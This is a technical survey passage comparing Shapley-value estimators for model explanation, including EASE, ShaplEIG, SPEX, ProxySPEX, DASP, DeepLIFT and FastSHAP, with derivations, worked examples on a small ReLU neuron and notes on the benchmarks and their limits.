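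Their estimator, EASE, chooses the sampling probabilities and the surrogate together to minimise this error. It fits a first surrogate to a pilot sample, finds where that surrogate is least accurate, and uses the result to set the probabilities for drawing new coalitions. They report lower errors than existing estimators with the same number of evaluations. The theory covers independently drawn coalitions, and the approximation is accurate once the number of evaluations exceeds the number of features by a factor that grows as a power of log *N*.

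EASE changes its sampling plan once, after the pilot, whereas ShaplEIG (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses every new coalition based on the previous ones. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty for every coalition. The surrogate treats coalitions as similar if they differ in few features, and learns from the data how much each feature matters to this similarity. At each step, ShaplEIG evaluates the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

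Finding that coalition would normally be a hard calculation. Because the Shapley values are a linear function of the coalition values, Rundel and colleagues could derive a formula for the expected gain and compute it in polynomial time. The estimator is consistent, but how well the coalitions are chosen depends on the Gaussian process's assumptions about similarity. In their tests, with 8 to 101 players, it was more accurate than existing methods when the number of evaluations was small. They designed it for cases where each evaluation takes a lot of computation, such as retraining a model without some of its data. For a network that runs in milliseconds, choosing the coalitions could take more time than it saves.

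### Accuracy on equal budgets

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* compares eleven estimators on eight value functions, with about 100 evaluations per feature. The table shows the mean squared error for seven of the estimators on five of the value functions. DistilBERT is a language model that classifies film reviews, ViT is an image classifier, and the other three are boosted trees trained on tabular data. The errors are in squared units of each model's output, so they can be compared only within a column.

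| Estimator | DistilBERT | ViT | Cancer | NHANES | Crime | Average rank, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 14 | 16 | 30 | 79 | 101 | |
| Evaluations | 1,440 | 1,705 | 2,281 | 5,864 | 11,126 | |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻² | 4.7 × 10⁻² | 36 | 7.75 |
| Permutation sampling | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.75 | 3.25 |
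| Boosted trees, uncorrected | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 | 5.00 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| FFD-RD | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | – | – | 5.75 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 | 1.50 |

Permutation sampling's squared error is 3 to 8 times that of Leverage SHAP. Because this error is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, permutation sampling would need roughly 3 to 8 times as many evaluations to match Leverage SHAP. OddSHAP's advantage is much larger on the trees than on the two neural networks, where RegressionMSR is slightly more accurate.

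Six of the eight value functions come from boosted trees, because exact values are available for them even with many features. This probably favours estimators that use trees as surrogates. The type of model can matter a lot for FFD-RD, which assumes no interactions among five or more features. It has the lowest error of any estimator on the Cancer data, but is less accurate than permutation sampling on both neural networks, which have many such interactions. These are the only neural networks in the comparison, and they have just 14 and 16 features.

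### Long prompts

A prompt to a language model can have hundreds of words or sentences, and each evaluation requires running a large model. The estimators developed for this setting assume that only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for inputs of about 1,000 features that finds the few large Fourier terms without listing the enormous number of possible ones.

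SPEX evaluates structured sets of coalitions that divide the Fourier terms into 256 groups and give only the sum of the coefficients in each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient. SPEX identifies it by repeating the evaluations with certain features switched between present and absent. This reverses the coefficient's sign if its set of features contains an odd number of the switched ones, so the pattern of signs over several repetitions identifies the set. The switches follow an error-correcting code, a telecommunications technique for recovering a message even if some of the signals are wrong. SPEX uses three different groupings and subtracts the terms it has found to help separate the rest.

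For example, in the film review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, whereas SPEX attributes the positive effect to the two words together.

SPEX needs about 20,000 evaluations for 100 features, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many because it also exploits the tendency of interactions in language models to be hierarchical. This means that if a set of features has a large Fourier term, so do most of the sets formed by removing one feature from it. In 20 samples from each of two tasks, more than 80% of these smaller sets also had terms among the largest. Boosted trees are good at learning this structure, so ProxySPEX fits them to randomly masked prompts and extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of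 the full set.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four tasks:

| Task | Model | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words |
| HotpotQA questions | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 64–128 sentences |
| DROP reading comprehension | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 256–512 words |
| Image captions | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words |

The budgets ranged from 2 to 8 times *N* log₂ *N* evaluations, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. ProxySPEX had an *R*² (the share of the output's variance that the predictions explain) about 15% to 25% higher on new random masks than an additive model with an L1 penalty.

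Neither SPEX nor ProxySPEX has a proven error bound for these tasks. Kang and colleagues leave the theory to future work and warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. In their comparison on HotpotQA, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary than other interaction methods did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are a flat list, while SPEX returns combinations. The overlap therefore provides only limited support, because it doesn't test whether the combinations are right.

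Both methods can convert their surrogates into Shapley values, but a high *R*² doesn't guarantee that those values are accurate. Random masks hide about half of the features, while the Shapley value gives the same weight to every coalition size. Suppose a model sums the separate effects of 100 features and adds 1 if all of them are present. Random masks will practically never include the full input, so an additive surrogate would predict the model's outputs on them almost perfectly. But it would underestimate every feature's Shapley value by 0.01, so the values would sum to 1 less than completeness requires.

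Uncorrected boosted trees are equivalent to ProxySPEX with all its Fourier terms kept, so their row in the benchmark table gives some direct evidence about ProxySPEX. Their Shapley values were less accurate than Leverage SHAP's on all five value functions shown. RegressionMSR, which corrects the same kind of trees, had a lower error than the uncorrected trees in every column. Neither study has a comparable test of estimation error for long prompts, where exact Shapley values are unavailable.

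## How DASP replaces coalitions with distributions

All the estimators in the previous section run the model on a sample of coalitions. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), which Ancona and colleagues designed for neural networks, replaces the sampled coalitions with a probability distribution that it feeds through the layers. A single pass approximates the network's average output over all coalitions of a given size.

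*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes model-agnostic estimators, such as permutation sampling and KernelSHAP, from model-specific ones, which use the model's structure. Model-agnostic estimators give results that vary randomly from run to run. Model-specific estimators are much faster but depend on assumptions about the model. DASP is model-specific because it needs the network's weights and a formula for each type of layer. It returns the same attributions every time.

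### One average for each coalition size

DASP starts from the third reading of the Shapley formula, in which every coalition size has the same total weight:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_k\bigl[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_k\bigl[f(x_S)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here 𝔼 with the subscript *k* is the average over all coalitions *S* that have *k* members and leave out feature *i*. The formula is exact and contains only 2*N* averages, but each average covers many coalitions. With 18 features, 24,310 coalitions of eight features leave out a given feature.

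The idea of estimating these averages directly comes from *A linear approximation method for the Shapley value* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2008), which studies weighted voting games. In these games, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition has a value of 1 if its votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise. A player contributes 1 to a coalition that reaches the quota only with that player's votes, and 0 to any other. The player's average contribution at size *k* is therefore the probability that the total votes of *k* random other players fall within a certain range, which can be estimated without listing coalitions.

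A weighted voting game is the same as an artificial neuron that outputs 1 when its weighted sum reaches a threshold. DASP extends the idea to networks with many neurons and with outputs other than 0 and 1.

### The first layer as a random draw

Each unit in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum of the features. With a baseline of zero, an absent feature adds nothing to this sum. If the coalition is a random set of *k* features, the sum is therefore the total of *k* of the features' contributions, drawn at random without replacement.

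For unit *j* with weights *w* and bias *b*, the other *N* − 1 features have contributions with the following mean and variance:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l \ne i} w_{jl}\,x_l \qquad\qquad s_j^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l \ne i} (w_{jl}\,x_l)^2 - m_j^2$$

The sum over a random coalition of size *k* then has the mean and variance

$$\mu_j = b_j + k\,m_j \qquad\qquad v_j = k\,s_j^2\,\frac{N-1-k}{N-2}$$

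The fraction in the variance is there because the draws are not independent. Once the coalition includes a large contribution, that contribution is no longer available, so the remaining draws tend to be smaller. Any two draws have the same covariance *c*. If the coalition takes in all *N* − 1 features, the sum is certain and its variance is zero, so

$$(N-1)\,s_j^2 + (N-1)(N-2)\,c = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = -\frac{s_j^2}{N-2}$$

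The variance of the sum of *k* draws is *k s*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*c*, which simplifies to the formula above. This variance is zero for the empty coalition and for the full set of other features, and largest for coalitions of about half the features.

These two formulas are exact. DASP introduces an approximation when it treats the sum's distribution as Gaussian, a bell curve with this mean and variance. Ancona and colleagues justify this with a 1972 theorem by von Bahr, which applies under mild conditions when the sum has many terms.

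Fatima and colleagues apply the bell curve to voting in the European Union. The Nice European Council set a rule for a union of 27 countries that required a proposal to win 255 of 345 votes, among other conditions. Germany had 29 votes, so it was decisive if the countries already in favour had between 226 and 254. By the formulas above, 20 of the other 26 countries, picked at random, have a combined total of 243 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 18.5. Approximating that total with a bell curve gives a probability of about 56% that it falls in the decisive range, with no need to go through the 230,230 possible sets of 20 countries.

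The same formulas work for a baseline other than zero. If absent features take the values β, the user replaces each *x_l* with *x_l* − β*_l* and adds the weighted sum of the baseline values to the unit's bias. The choice of baseline can matter a great deal, because zero may have no particular meaning. In a linear model described by Chen and colleagues, a man's sex has an attribution of 0 when men are coded as 0 and −10 when men are coded as 1, although both versions of the model make the same predictions.

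### Passing means and variances through the network

After the first layer, DASP has a mean and a variance for every unit, and needs to find the mean of the output. *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions* (2021) notes that the distribution of a network's output generally has no closed form, because networks are highly non-linear. DASP therefore approximates the distribution one layer at a time.

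DASP does this with a lightweight probabilistic network, which Gast and Roth (2018) developed in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are when its inputs are noisy. Each unit holds a mean and a variance instead of a single number, and each layer computes new means and variances from the ones it receives. Ancona and colleagues kept this method but replaced the input noise with the random choice of coalition.

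DASP converts each layer by moment matching. It treats the layer's inputs as independent Gaussians, computes the mean and variance of the output, and passes on a Gaussian with that mean and variance, even if the output's true distribution is not Gaussian. Statisticians call this layer-by-layer procedure assumed density filtering.

A linear layer, such as a fully connected layer, a convolution or mean pooling, has simple rules:

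$$\mu' = W\mu + b \qquad\qquad v' = (W \circ W)\,v$$

The symbol ∘ means that each weight is multiplied by itself. The rule for the mean is exact even if the incoming values are correlated or far from Gaussian, but the rule for the variance is exact only if they are uncorrelated.

A ReLU is the cut-off at zero in the four-feature neuron, max(0, *z*). For a Gaussian input with mean μ, variance *v* and standard deviation σ, its output has the mean and variance

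$$\mu' = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

$$v' = (\mu^2 + v)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu\,\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \mu'^2$$

where φ, written without a subscript, is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of that point. If μ is far above zero, the ReLU leaves both numbers almost unchanged, and if μ is far below zero, both become almost zero. The interesting cases lie in between. With a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, the average output is 0.564, while the output at the average input is 0. This is why DASP has to carry variances along even though it needs only the mean at the end.

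A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant *c*, whereas a ReLU sets them to zero. It equals the ReLU of the input minus *c* times the ReLU of the negated input, so Gast and Roth derive its formulas from those of the ReLU.

Max pooling returns the largest of several values. For two independent Gaussians *A* and *B*, let θ be the square root of the sum of their variances and let α be the difference of their means divided by θ. The mean of the larger one is

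$$\mu' = \mu_A\,\Phi(\alpha) + \mu_B\,\Phi(-\alpha) + \theta\,\varphi(\alpha)$$

and the variance has a similar formula. A pooling region usually has more than two values, so the program takes the maximum of two, treats the result as a new Gaussian and compares it with the next. The answer depends slightly on the order. Gast and Roth combine values horizontally first and then vertically, which runs faster, and found that a more careful ordering made no significant difference to performance in their networks.

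At each layer, moment matching gives the Gaussian closest to the true output distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, provided the previous layer's approximation was correct. The optimisation is greedy because it fits the layers one at a time, in order, and it does not bound the error at the final output.

### The algorithm and its cost

For each feature *i* and each coalition size *k*, DASP takes four steps:

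1. Compute the mean and variance of every first-layer sum over *k* random other features.
2. Pass them through the remaining layers and record the mean output.
3. Add feature *i*'s own contribution to every first-layer mean, leave the variances as they were, and pass the result through the remaining layers again.
4. Subtract the first mean output from the second.

The variances stay the same in step 3 because feature *i* is certain to be present, so it shifts the sums without adding randomness. The approximate Shapley value is the average of these differences over all coalition sizes.

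With *N* features and *N* coalition sizes, there are *N*² differences to compute, and Ancona and colleagues count each one as a network evaluation. They also propose testing only *K* sizes, spaced evenly from small to large, which reduces the count to *K* × *N*. For an image of 784 pixels, testing ten sizes instead of all of them reduces the count from 614,656 to 7,840.

Each difference takes two passes, and each pass takes about twice the operations of an ordinary forward run because it handles variances as well as means. DASP therefore takes the equivalent of about 4*N*² ordinary evaluations, or 4*KN* with *K* sizes. For the Parkinson's network, that is about 1,300 with all 18 sizes, or 0.5% of the 262,144 required for exact values. With fewer than eight features, exact calculation takes less computation than full DASP. In practice, a probabilistic pass can be more than twice as slow as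 an ordinary one. On an image network for estimating motion, Gast and Roth measured 106 frames per second for their version of the ordinary network and 38 for the probabilistic one.

Permutation sampling needs about *N* evaluations per random order, so DASP with *K* coalition sizes takes about as much computation as sampling 4*K* orders, regardless of the number of features. With ten sizes, DASP is worth using only if it is more accurate than permutation sampling with 40 orders.

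### No occluded input reaches the original network

Occlusion and the sampling estimators run the model on inputs in which the baseline replaces some features. DASP instead computes means and variances from the features' values and the first-layer weights, then passes these through a converted copy of the network, so it never runs the original network on a coalition.

When the coalition size *k* is 0 or *N* − 1, the distribution has zero variance, so the converted network gives the same output as the original would on the corresponding input. The difference in output with and without the feature is then the feature's effect on its own for *k* = 0, and its occlusion score for *k* = *N* − 1. At every size in between, the distribution represents many coalitions at once, and the converted network's result may not equal the average of the original network's outputs over those coalitions.

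DASP thus avoids the repeated runs of sampling, but it still estimates an average over altered inputs. A sampling estimator records the network's outputs for specific coalitions, and a user can check an explanation against them. DASP doesn't produce these outputs, so a user has to run the network separately to see what it does when features are missing.

### The four-feature neuron under DASP

The neuron from the first section outputs max(0, sum), and its features contribute 2, 1, 1 and −2. To attribute its output to A, DASP uses the contributions of the other three features, 1, 1 and −2, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. With *N* = 4, the fraction in the variance formula is (3 − *k*)/2.

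| Size *k* | Mean of the others' sum | Variance | Mean output without A | Mean output with A | Difference | Exact difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.564 | 2.050 | 1.486 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.564 | 2.050 | 1.486 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average difference is 1.743, compared with an exact Shapley value of 1.667. The whole error comes from the two middle rows, where a bell curve replaces three equally likely sums. At size 1, for example, the others' sum is 1, 1 or −2. Adding A makes it 3, 3 or 0, which is never negative, so the cut-off has no effect. The bell curve has the same mean and variance, but 7.9% of it lies below zero, and setting those values to zero raises the mean output from 2 to 2.050. Without A, the bell curve gives a mean output of 0.564, below the true value of 0.667.

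The same calculation for the other features gives 0.859 for B and C (exact value 0.833) and −1.325 for D (exact value −1.333). D has the smallest error because the other three features' contributions are all positive and similar in size. The sums without D therefore stay well above the cut-off, where the ReLU changes nothing and the shape of the distribution doesn't matter.

Permutation sampling needs about 67 orders for its standard error on A to fall to 0.076, the size of DASP's error. If each order is paired with its reverse, about 48 orders are enough. Matching DASP's error on D would take more than 10,000 orders. DASP is still not a sensible choice for the neuron, because 16 evaluations give the exact answer and DASP requires the equivalent of 64.

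The four attributions add up to 2.136, although the output is 2. In an exact calculation, the output "with *i*" at size *k* and the output "without *i*" at size *k* + 1, each averaged over all features, both equal the average output over all coalitions of size *k* + 1. They cancel when the differences are added up, leaving only the full output minus the baseline output, so completeness holds. Under DASP, the two averages come from different sets of bell curves and no longer agree exactly, which leaves a remainder at each size.

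A user can restore completeness by subtracting an equal share of the excess from each feature, here 0.034. Because the exact Shapley values have the correct total, this always reduces the sum of squared errors, by the squared excess divided by *N*. For the neuron, the root-mean-square error drops from 0.043 to 0.025. The correction is not part of DASP. Its drawback is that a feature whose exact Shapley value is zero no longer receives an attribution of zero.

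### The variance factor in the printed algorithm

Anyone who programs DASP from the paper should check one line of its pseudocode. The general formula in the text describes a coalition of *k* features drawn from all *N*, for which the variance factor is

$$k\,\frac{N-k}{N-1}$$

That is correct as it stands. But the pseudocode first removes feature *i* and computes the mean and variance of the *N* − 1 features that remain, and then applies the same factor. With *N* − 1 features left to draw from, the factor should be

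$$k\,\frac{N-1-k}{N-2}$$

The error is easiest to see at *k* = *N* − 1, where the coalition contains every other feature. Nothing about the coalition is random, so the variance of the sum should be zero, but the printed factor equals 1 and gives the sum the variance of a single draw. In a copy of the paper dated May 2019, which Ancona and colleagues published on Disney Research's website, the same line has the factor *k*(*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1). That factor is wrong for a coalition of one feature, because it makes the variance zero even though the sum depends entirely on which feature is drawn.

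In the neuron, the factor in the later version changes the results noticeably.

| Feature | Exact | DASP, correct factor | DASP, printed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.667 | 1.743 | 1.602 |
| B | 0.833 | 0.859 | 0.804 |
| C | 0.833 | 0.859 | 0.804 |
| D | −1.333 | −1.325 | −1.322 |
| Sum | 2 | 2.136 | 1.888 |

With the printed factor, A's error is slightly smaller, but only because two errors of opposite sign partly cancel. The difference at size 3 should be exactly 2, but it comes out as 1.486.

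The slip matters less as the number of features grows. The printed formula makes the variance 6% too large for coalitions of nine out of 18 features, and 0.1% too large for coalitions of 392 out of 784 pixels in an image. The slip therefore probably had little effect on the experiments with DNA sequences and images, even if the software contained the same formula.

### Where the approximation loses accuracy

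The neuron has a single unit, so its only error comes from approximating the shape of the first-layer sum's distribution. That error shrinks when many features contribute similar amounts, and it can be large when few do. Fatima and colleagues found a similar pattern in voting games, where their method's average percentage error fell as the number of players rose and was lower for players with close to average weight.

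A bell curve can be a poor fit even when there are many features, because a unit may depend on only a few of them. For example, a convolutional filter might cover 25 pixels of a 784-pixel image, including the one under examination. If the coalition contains ten random other pixels, there is a 73% chance that none is among the filter's other 24. The true distribution of the filter's sum then has a tall spike at one value and a thin scatter around it, which a bell curve describes badly. The problem is less severe for larger coalitions.

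In deeper networks, the output of each ReLU adds a further error. When A is absent and one other feature is present, the ReLU formulas give the neuron's output a mean of 0.564 and a standard deviation of 0.826. DASP passes on a Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation, and a quarter of that Gaussian lies below zero, although a ReLU never outputs a negative value. This doesn't affect a linear output layer, which uses only the mean, but a second ReLU would cut off values that could not have occurred.

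Testing fewer coalition sizes saves time but can miss changes between them. A PyTorch program for DASP, *Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation*, splits the sizes into *K* consecutive groups and takes one from the middle of each. With *K* = 2, it picks sizes 1 and 3 for the neuron. A's attribution stays at 1.743, but D's moves from −1.325 to −1.658, because adding D to an empty coalition has no effect and neither chosen size reflects this. With hundreds of features, the average contribution usually changes gradually from one size to the next, so a few sizes can represent the rest.

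Programmers also introduce a small error on purpose, because the ReLU formulas divide by the standard deviation and fail when the variance is zero. Gast and Roth add 0.0001 to every variance, and the PyTorch program adds 0.001. With the larger constant, a ReLU whose input is exactly 0 has a mean output of 0.013 instead of 0.

A sampling estimator becomes more accurate with more evaluations, but DASP doesn't once it covers every coalition size. Ancona and colleagues state that it is not guaranteed to recover the exact Shapley values. Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal the error, because DASP always returns the same attributions. The completeness gap gives a partial check that requires only two ordinary evaluations, but errors of opposite sign can cancel in the sum of the attributions.

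### Hidden units that move together

The most serious assumption is that the units in a layer are independent. They almost never are, because they all depend on the same coalition. If a feature with large weights is present, many units change at once.

DASP can go wrong on a small network with two hidden units, both identical to the four-feature neuron, whose output is max(0, first unit − second unit). The two units always have equal outputs, so the network outputs 0 for every coalition and every Shapley value is 0.

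DASP gives the correct mean for each hidden unit's difference, which is 0. For the variance, it adds the variances of the two units as if they were independent:

$$\text{DASP: } v + v = 2v \qquad\qquad \text{true: } v + v - 2v = 0$$

The input to the final ReLU is then a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2*v*, so its mean output is √(*v*/π) when it should be 0. When A joins one or two other features, the variance *v* of each hidden unit rises from 0.682 to 1.740, which raises the mean output by 0.278, from 0.466 to 0.744. At sizes 0 and 3 there is no randomness, so the difference is 0. The average over the four sizes is 0.139.

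| Feature | Exact Shapley value | DASP |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.139 |
| B | 0 | 0.077 |
| C | 0 | 0.077 |
| D | 0 | −0.060 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.233 |

DASP credits each feature for the uncertainty it adds to the hidden units, even though none of that uncertainty reaches the output. A trained network is unlikely to contain such a perfect pair, but it often has units that respond to similar patterns, and later layers may subtract one from another. If the weights have the same sign, the error goes in the opposite direction, because the sum of positively correlated units has a larger variance than DASP assumes.

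Tracking how units vary together would solve the problem in this example. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), which presents another explanation method based on assumed density filtering, writes the procedure with a covariance matrix, which has an entry for every pair of units. With the correct covariance, the variance of the difference is zero and so is the output. The drawback is that a layer of 1,000 units has about 500,000 distinct entries in its covariance matrix, compared with 1,000 variances, and each layer has to transform all of them. Ancona and colleagues allow for such changes, since DASP can use any probabilistic framework that supports the network's layers.

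### Which axioms DASP can violate

Shapley values satisfy the axioms by definition, but an approximation may not. In the earlier neuron example, the attributions add up to 2.136 while the output is 2, so completeness fails.

DASP violates the null-player axiom in the network with two hidden units, where all four features should receive zero. It satisfies the axiom when all of a feature's first-layer weights are zero, because steps 2 and 3 of the algorithm are then identical and the feature's attribution is exactly zero. A feature that enters the first layer but cancels out later is not guaranteed an attribution of zero.

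Symmetry fails in the same network. Since the output is always 0, swapping A and B changes nothing, yet DASP gives A almost twice as much attribution as B. DASP does give equal attributions to features that contribute equally to every first-layer unit, as B and C do here.

DASP preserves linearity when two subnetworks run side by side and a linear output layer takes a weighted sum of their results. Its attributions for the whole network are then the same weighted sum of its attributions for the subnetworks, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, whether or not the parts are correlated. But a network that computes the same total with its units arranged differently may receive different attributions.

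Because its attributions depend on how the network is arranged, DASP, like DeepLIFT, can also violate what Ancona and colleagues call implementation invariance, the condition that two networks that give the same output for every input should receive the same attributions. The network with two hidden units computes the same function as one whose weights are all zero, but DASP gives attributions of zero only to the second. Exact Shapley values always meet this condition because they depend only on the network's outputs, whereas DASP estimates them from the layers.

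DASP has none of these errors for a linear model, because the first-layer means determine the answer. Apart from the small constant added to the variances, it is also exact for a network with one hidden layer in which each unit takes a single feature as input and the output is the sum of the units. The other features don't affect a unit's sum, so there is no randomness to approximate. However, such a network has no interactions between features, so occlusion would give the same attributions with *N* + 1 evaluations.

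## How DASP and other methods for neural networks performed

DASP has no error bound, so only experiments can show how close it comes to the exact Shapley values. Ancona and colleagues tested it on three networks, always with a baseline of zero. They compared it with occlusion, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, permutation sampling and KernelSHAP without a regularisation penalty. Of these, only permutation sampling and KernelSHAP are certain to reach the exact values if they run for long enough.

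### Measuring error and cost

The first measure of error was the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical distance between an estimated Shapley value and the exact one:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat\phi_i - \phi_i\bigr)^2}$$

The second was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the features. It equals 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

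Two methods can have the same rank correlation but very different RMSEs. In the four-feature neuron, the occlusion scores of 2, 1, 1 and −2 have an RMSE of 0.39, about nine times DASP's 0.043. Both methods have a rank correlation of 1 because they correctly rank A first, B and C tied, and D last.

When Ancona and colleagues counted network evaluations, they doubled DASP's number to allow for the variances that its layers compute.

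Even the doubled count may be too low, because the paper's text counts the two passes for each feature and coalition size as one evaluation. For a network with 200 features, the doubled count is 80,000 evaluations, enough for about 400 orders of permutation sampling. Counting both passes gives 160,000, enough for about 800 orders. If the published charts use the same count as the text, they make DASP look up to twice as efficient relative to sampling as it is.

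### Parkinson's scores, DNA sequences and digits

The first network was the fully connected one that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 0 (healthy) to 176 (total disability). Its 18 features are the patient's age, sex and 16 voice measurements. One patient had a predicted score of 23.29. According to DASP, being male raised the score and his age lowered it. The researchers warn against judging such an explanation by intuition, even if a doctor might find it odd, because a network may have learned something that experts don't know or may rely on a misleading correlation. They instead compared the attributions with exact Shapley values for 100 test cases.

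DASP came closer to the exact Shapley values than occlusion, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, even when it tested only a few coalition sizes. The two sampling methods became more accurate than DASP, but only with many more evaluations.

The second network classified DNA sequences of 200 letters by whether they contained short patterns such as GATAA. It had two convolutional layers, a layer that averaged over all positions and one fully connected layer. Exact Shapley values were infeasible to compute, so Ancona and colleagues used permutation sampling as the reference, with about 800,000 iterations for each of 50 sequences. This took about 45 minutes. If an iteration is one network evaluation, as the short running time suggests, each reference value is an average over about 4,000 random orders.

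The task came from DeepLIFT's developers, who recommend a mixture of its rules for this network. That mixture was more accurate than the other methods that work backwards through the network, but less accurate than DASP and the sampling methods. KernelSHAP needed many more evaluations than DASP to reach the same rank correlation.

The third network was LeNet-5, a digit classifier from 1998 with two convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling, and three fully connected layers. The features were the 784 pixels in each of 50 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Computing the reference values by sampling took about 6 million evaluations and four hours. Ancona and colleagues don't say whether the 6 million is for each image or for all 50. If it is for each image, each reference value is an average over about 7,700 orders. If it is for all 50, the average is over only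 about 150 orders, and the reference values would be noisy.

Again, DASP was clearly more accurate than the other methods that don't converge to the exact values, and sampling needed many more evaluations to match it. In the example maps, the backward methods gave speckled results, and occlusion assigned too much importance to some areas and too little to others.

KernelSHAP did worse than plain permutation sampling on the digits. Ancona and colleagues suspect this is because it assumes linearity. The full regression makes no such assumption, but strong interactions do make KernelSHAP less accurate when the sample is limited.

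### How far the three experiments go

Ancona and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no table of errors, so the order of the methods is better established than the size of DASP's lead.

Part of that order is expected, because occlusion scores and Integrated Gradients are different quantities from the Shapley value and would differ from it even if computed exactly. The comparison with sampling is a harder test for DASP, and its lead would probably be smaller against a newer estimator such as Leverage SHAP.

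Most of each digit image is black. If black pixels have a value of zero, as in the usual encoding, they match the baseline, and every method in the comparison correctly gives them an attribution of zero. The average error over all 784 pixels then understates the typical error on the pixels that form the digit.

All three networks are small, with at most five layers of weights. In larger networks, DASP's errors could accumulate over more layers, and the experiments don't measure how quickly.

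### DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and the missing chain rule

DeepLIFT takes far less computation than DASP. It runs the network forward once on the input and once on the baseline, then makes a backward pass that divides the difference in output among the features, layer by layer.

Its simplest rule, Rescale, divides the change in a neuron's output among the inputs in proportion to what each added to the neuron's sum. In the four-feature neuron, the sum and the output both rise from 0 to 2, so Rescale credits the features with exactly what they added, which is 2, 1, 1 and −2. These credits correctly total 2, but Rescale ignores the cut-off at zero, which would affect the output if D were added early.

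The RevealCancel rule treats the positive and negative contributions as two players and averages over the two orders of adding them. The positive group, A, B and C, adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so it receives 3. D adds nothing if it comes first and −2 if it comes second, so it receives −1. Dividing the group's 3 among A, B and C in proportion to their contributions gives attributions of 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 and −1 for the four inputs. Their RMSE is 0.20, half that of Rescale.

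A layer-wise rule can approximate Shapley values for a single neuron, but chaining the layers together can give wrong attributions, because Shapley values don't obey the chain rule that makes backward passes work for gradients. Suppose an output is 1 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the network first joins features 1 and 2 with an AND, and then joins the result to feature 3 with another AND, the last step assigns 1/2 to each of its two inputs. Feature 3 keeps its 1/2, while features 1 and 2 get 1/4 each. All three attributions are wrong, even though every step uses exact Shapley values and the total is correct.

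DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed along with KernelSHAP, chains layers in the same way. Ancona and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it gives the same results as Rescale when the baseline is fixed at zero.

### Explainers that learn to predict Shapley values

Another way to save computation is to train a second network, called an explainer, that takes an input and returns its attributions in one forward run. FastSHAP trains its explainer with KernelSHAP's regression. Instead of solving the regression separately for every input, it adjusts the explainer's weights θ to reduce the average error over many inputs and coalitions:

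$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_x(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

FastSHAP draws the coalitions *S* from the KernelSHAP distribution. It also restores completeness by dividing any gap in the total equally among the features, a correction that would also help DASP. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, a perfectly trained explainer would return exact Shapley values, but actual explainers fall short, and training the same explainer twice gives different attributions. But because the developer does nearly all the computation in advance, users get explanations almost immediately.

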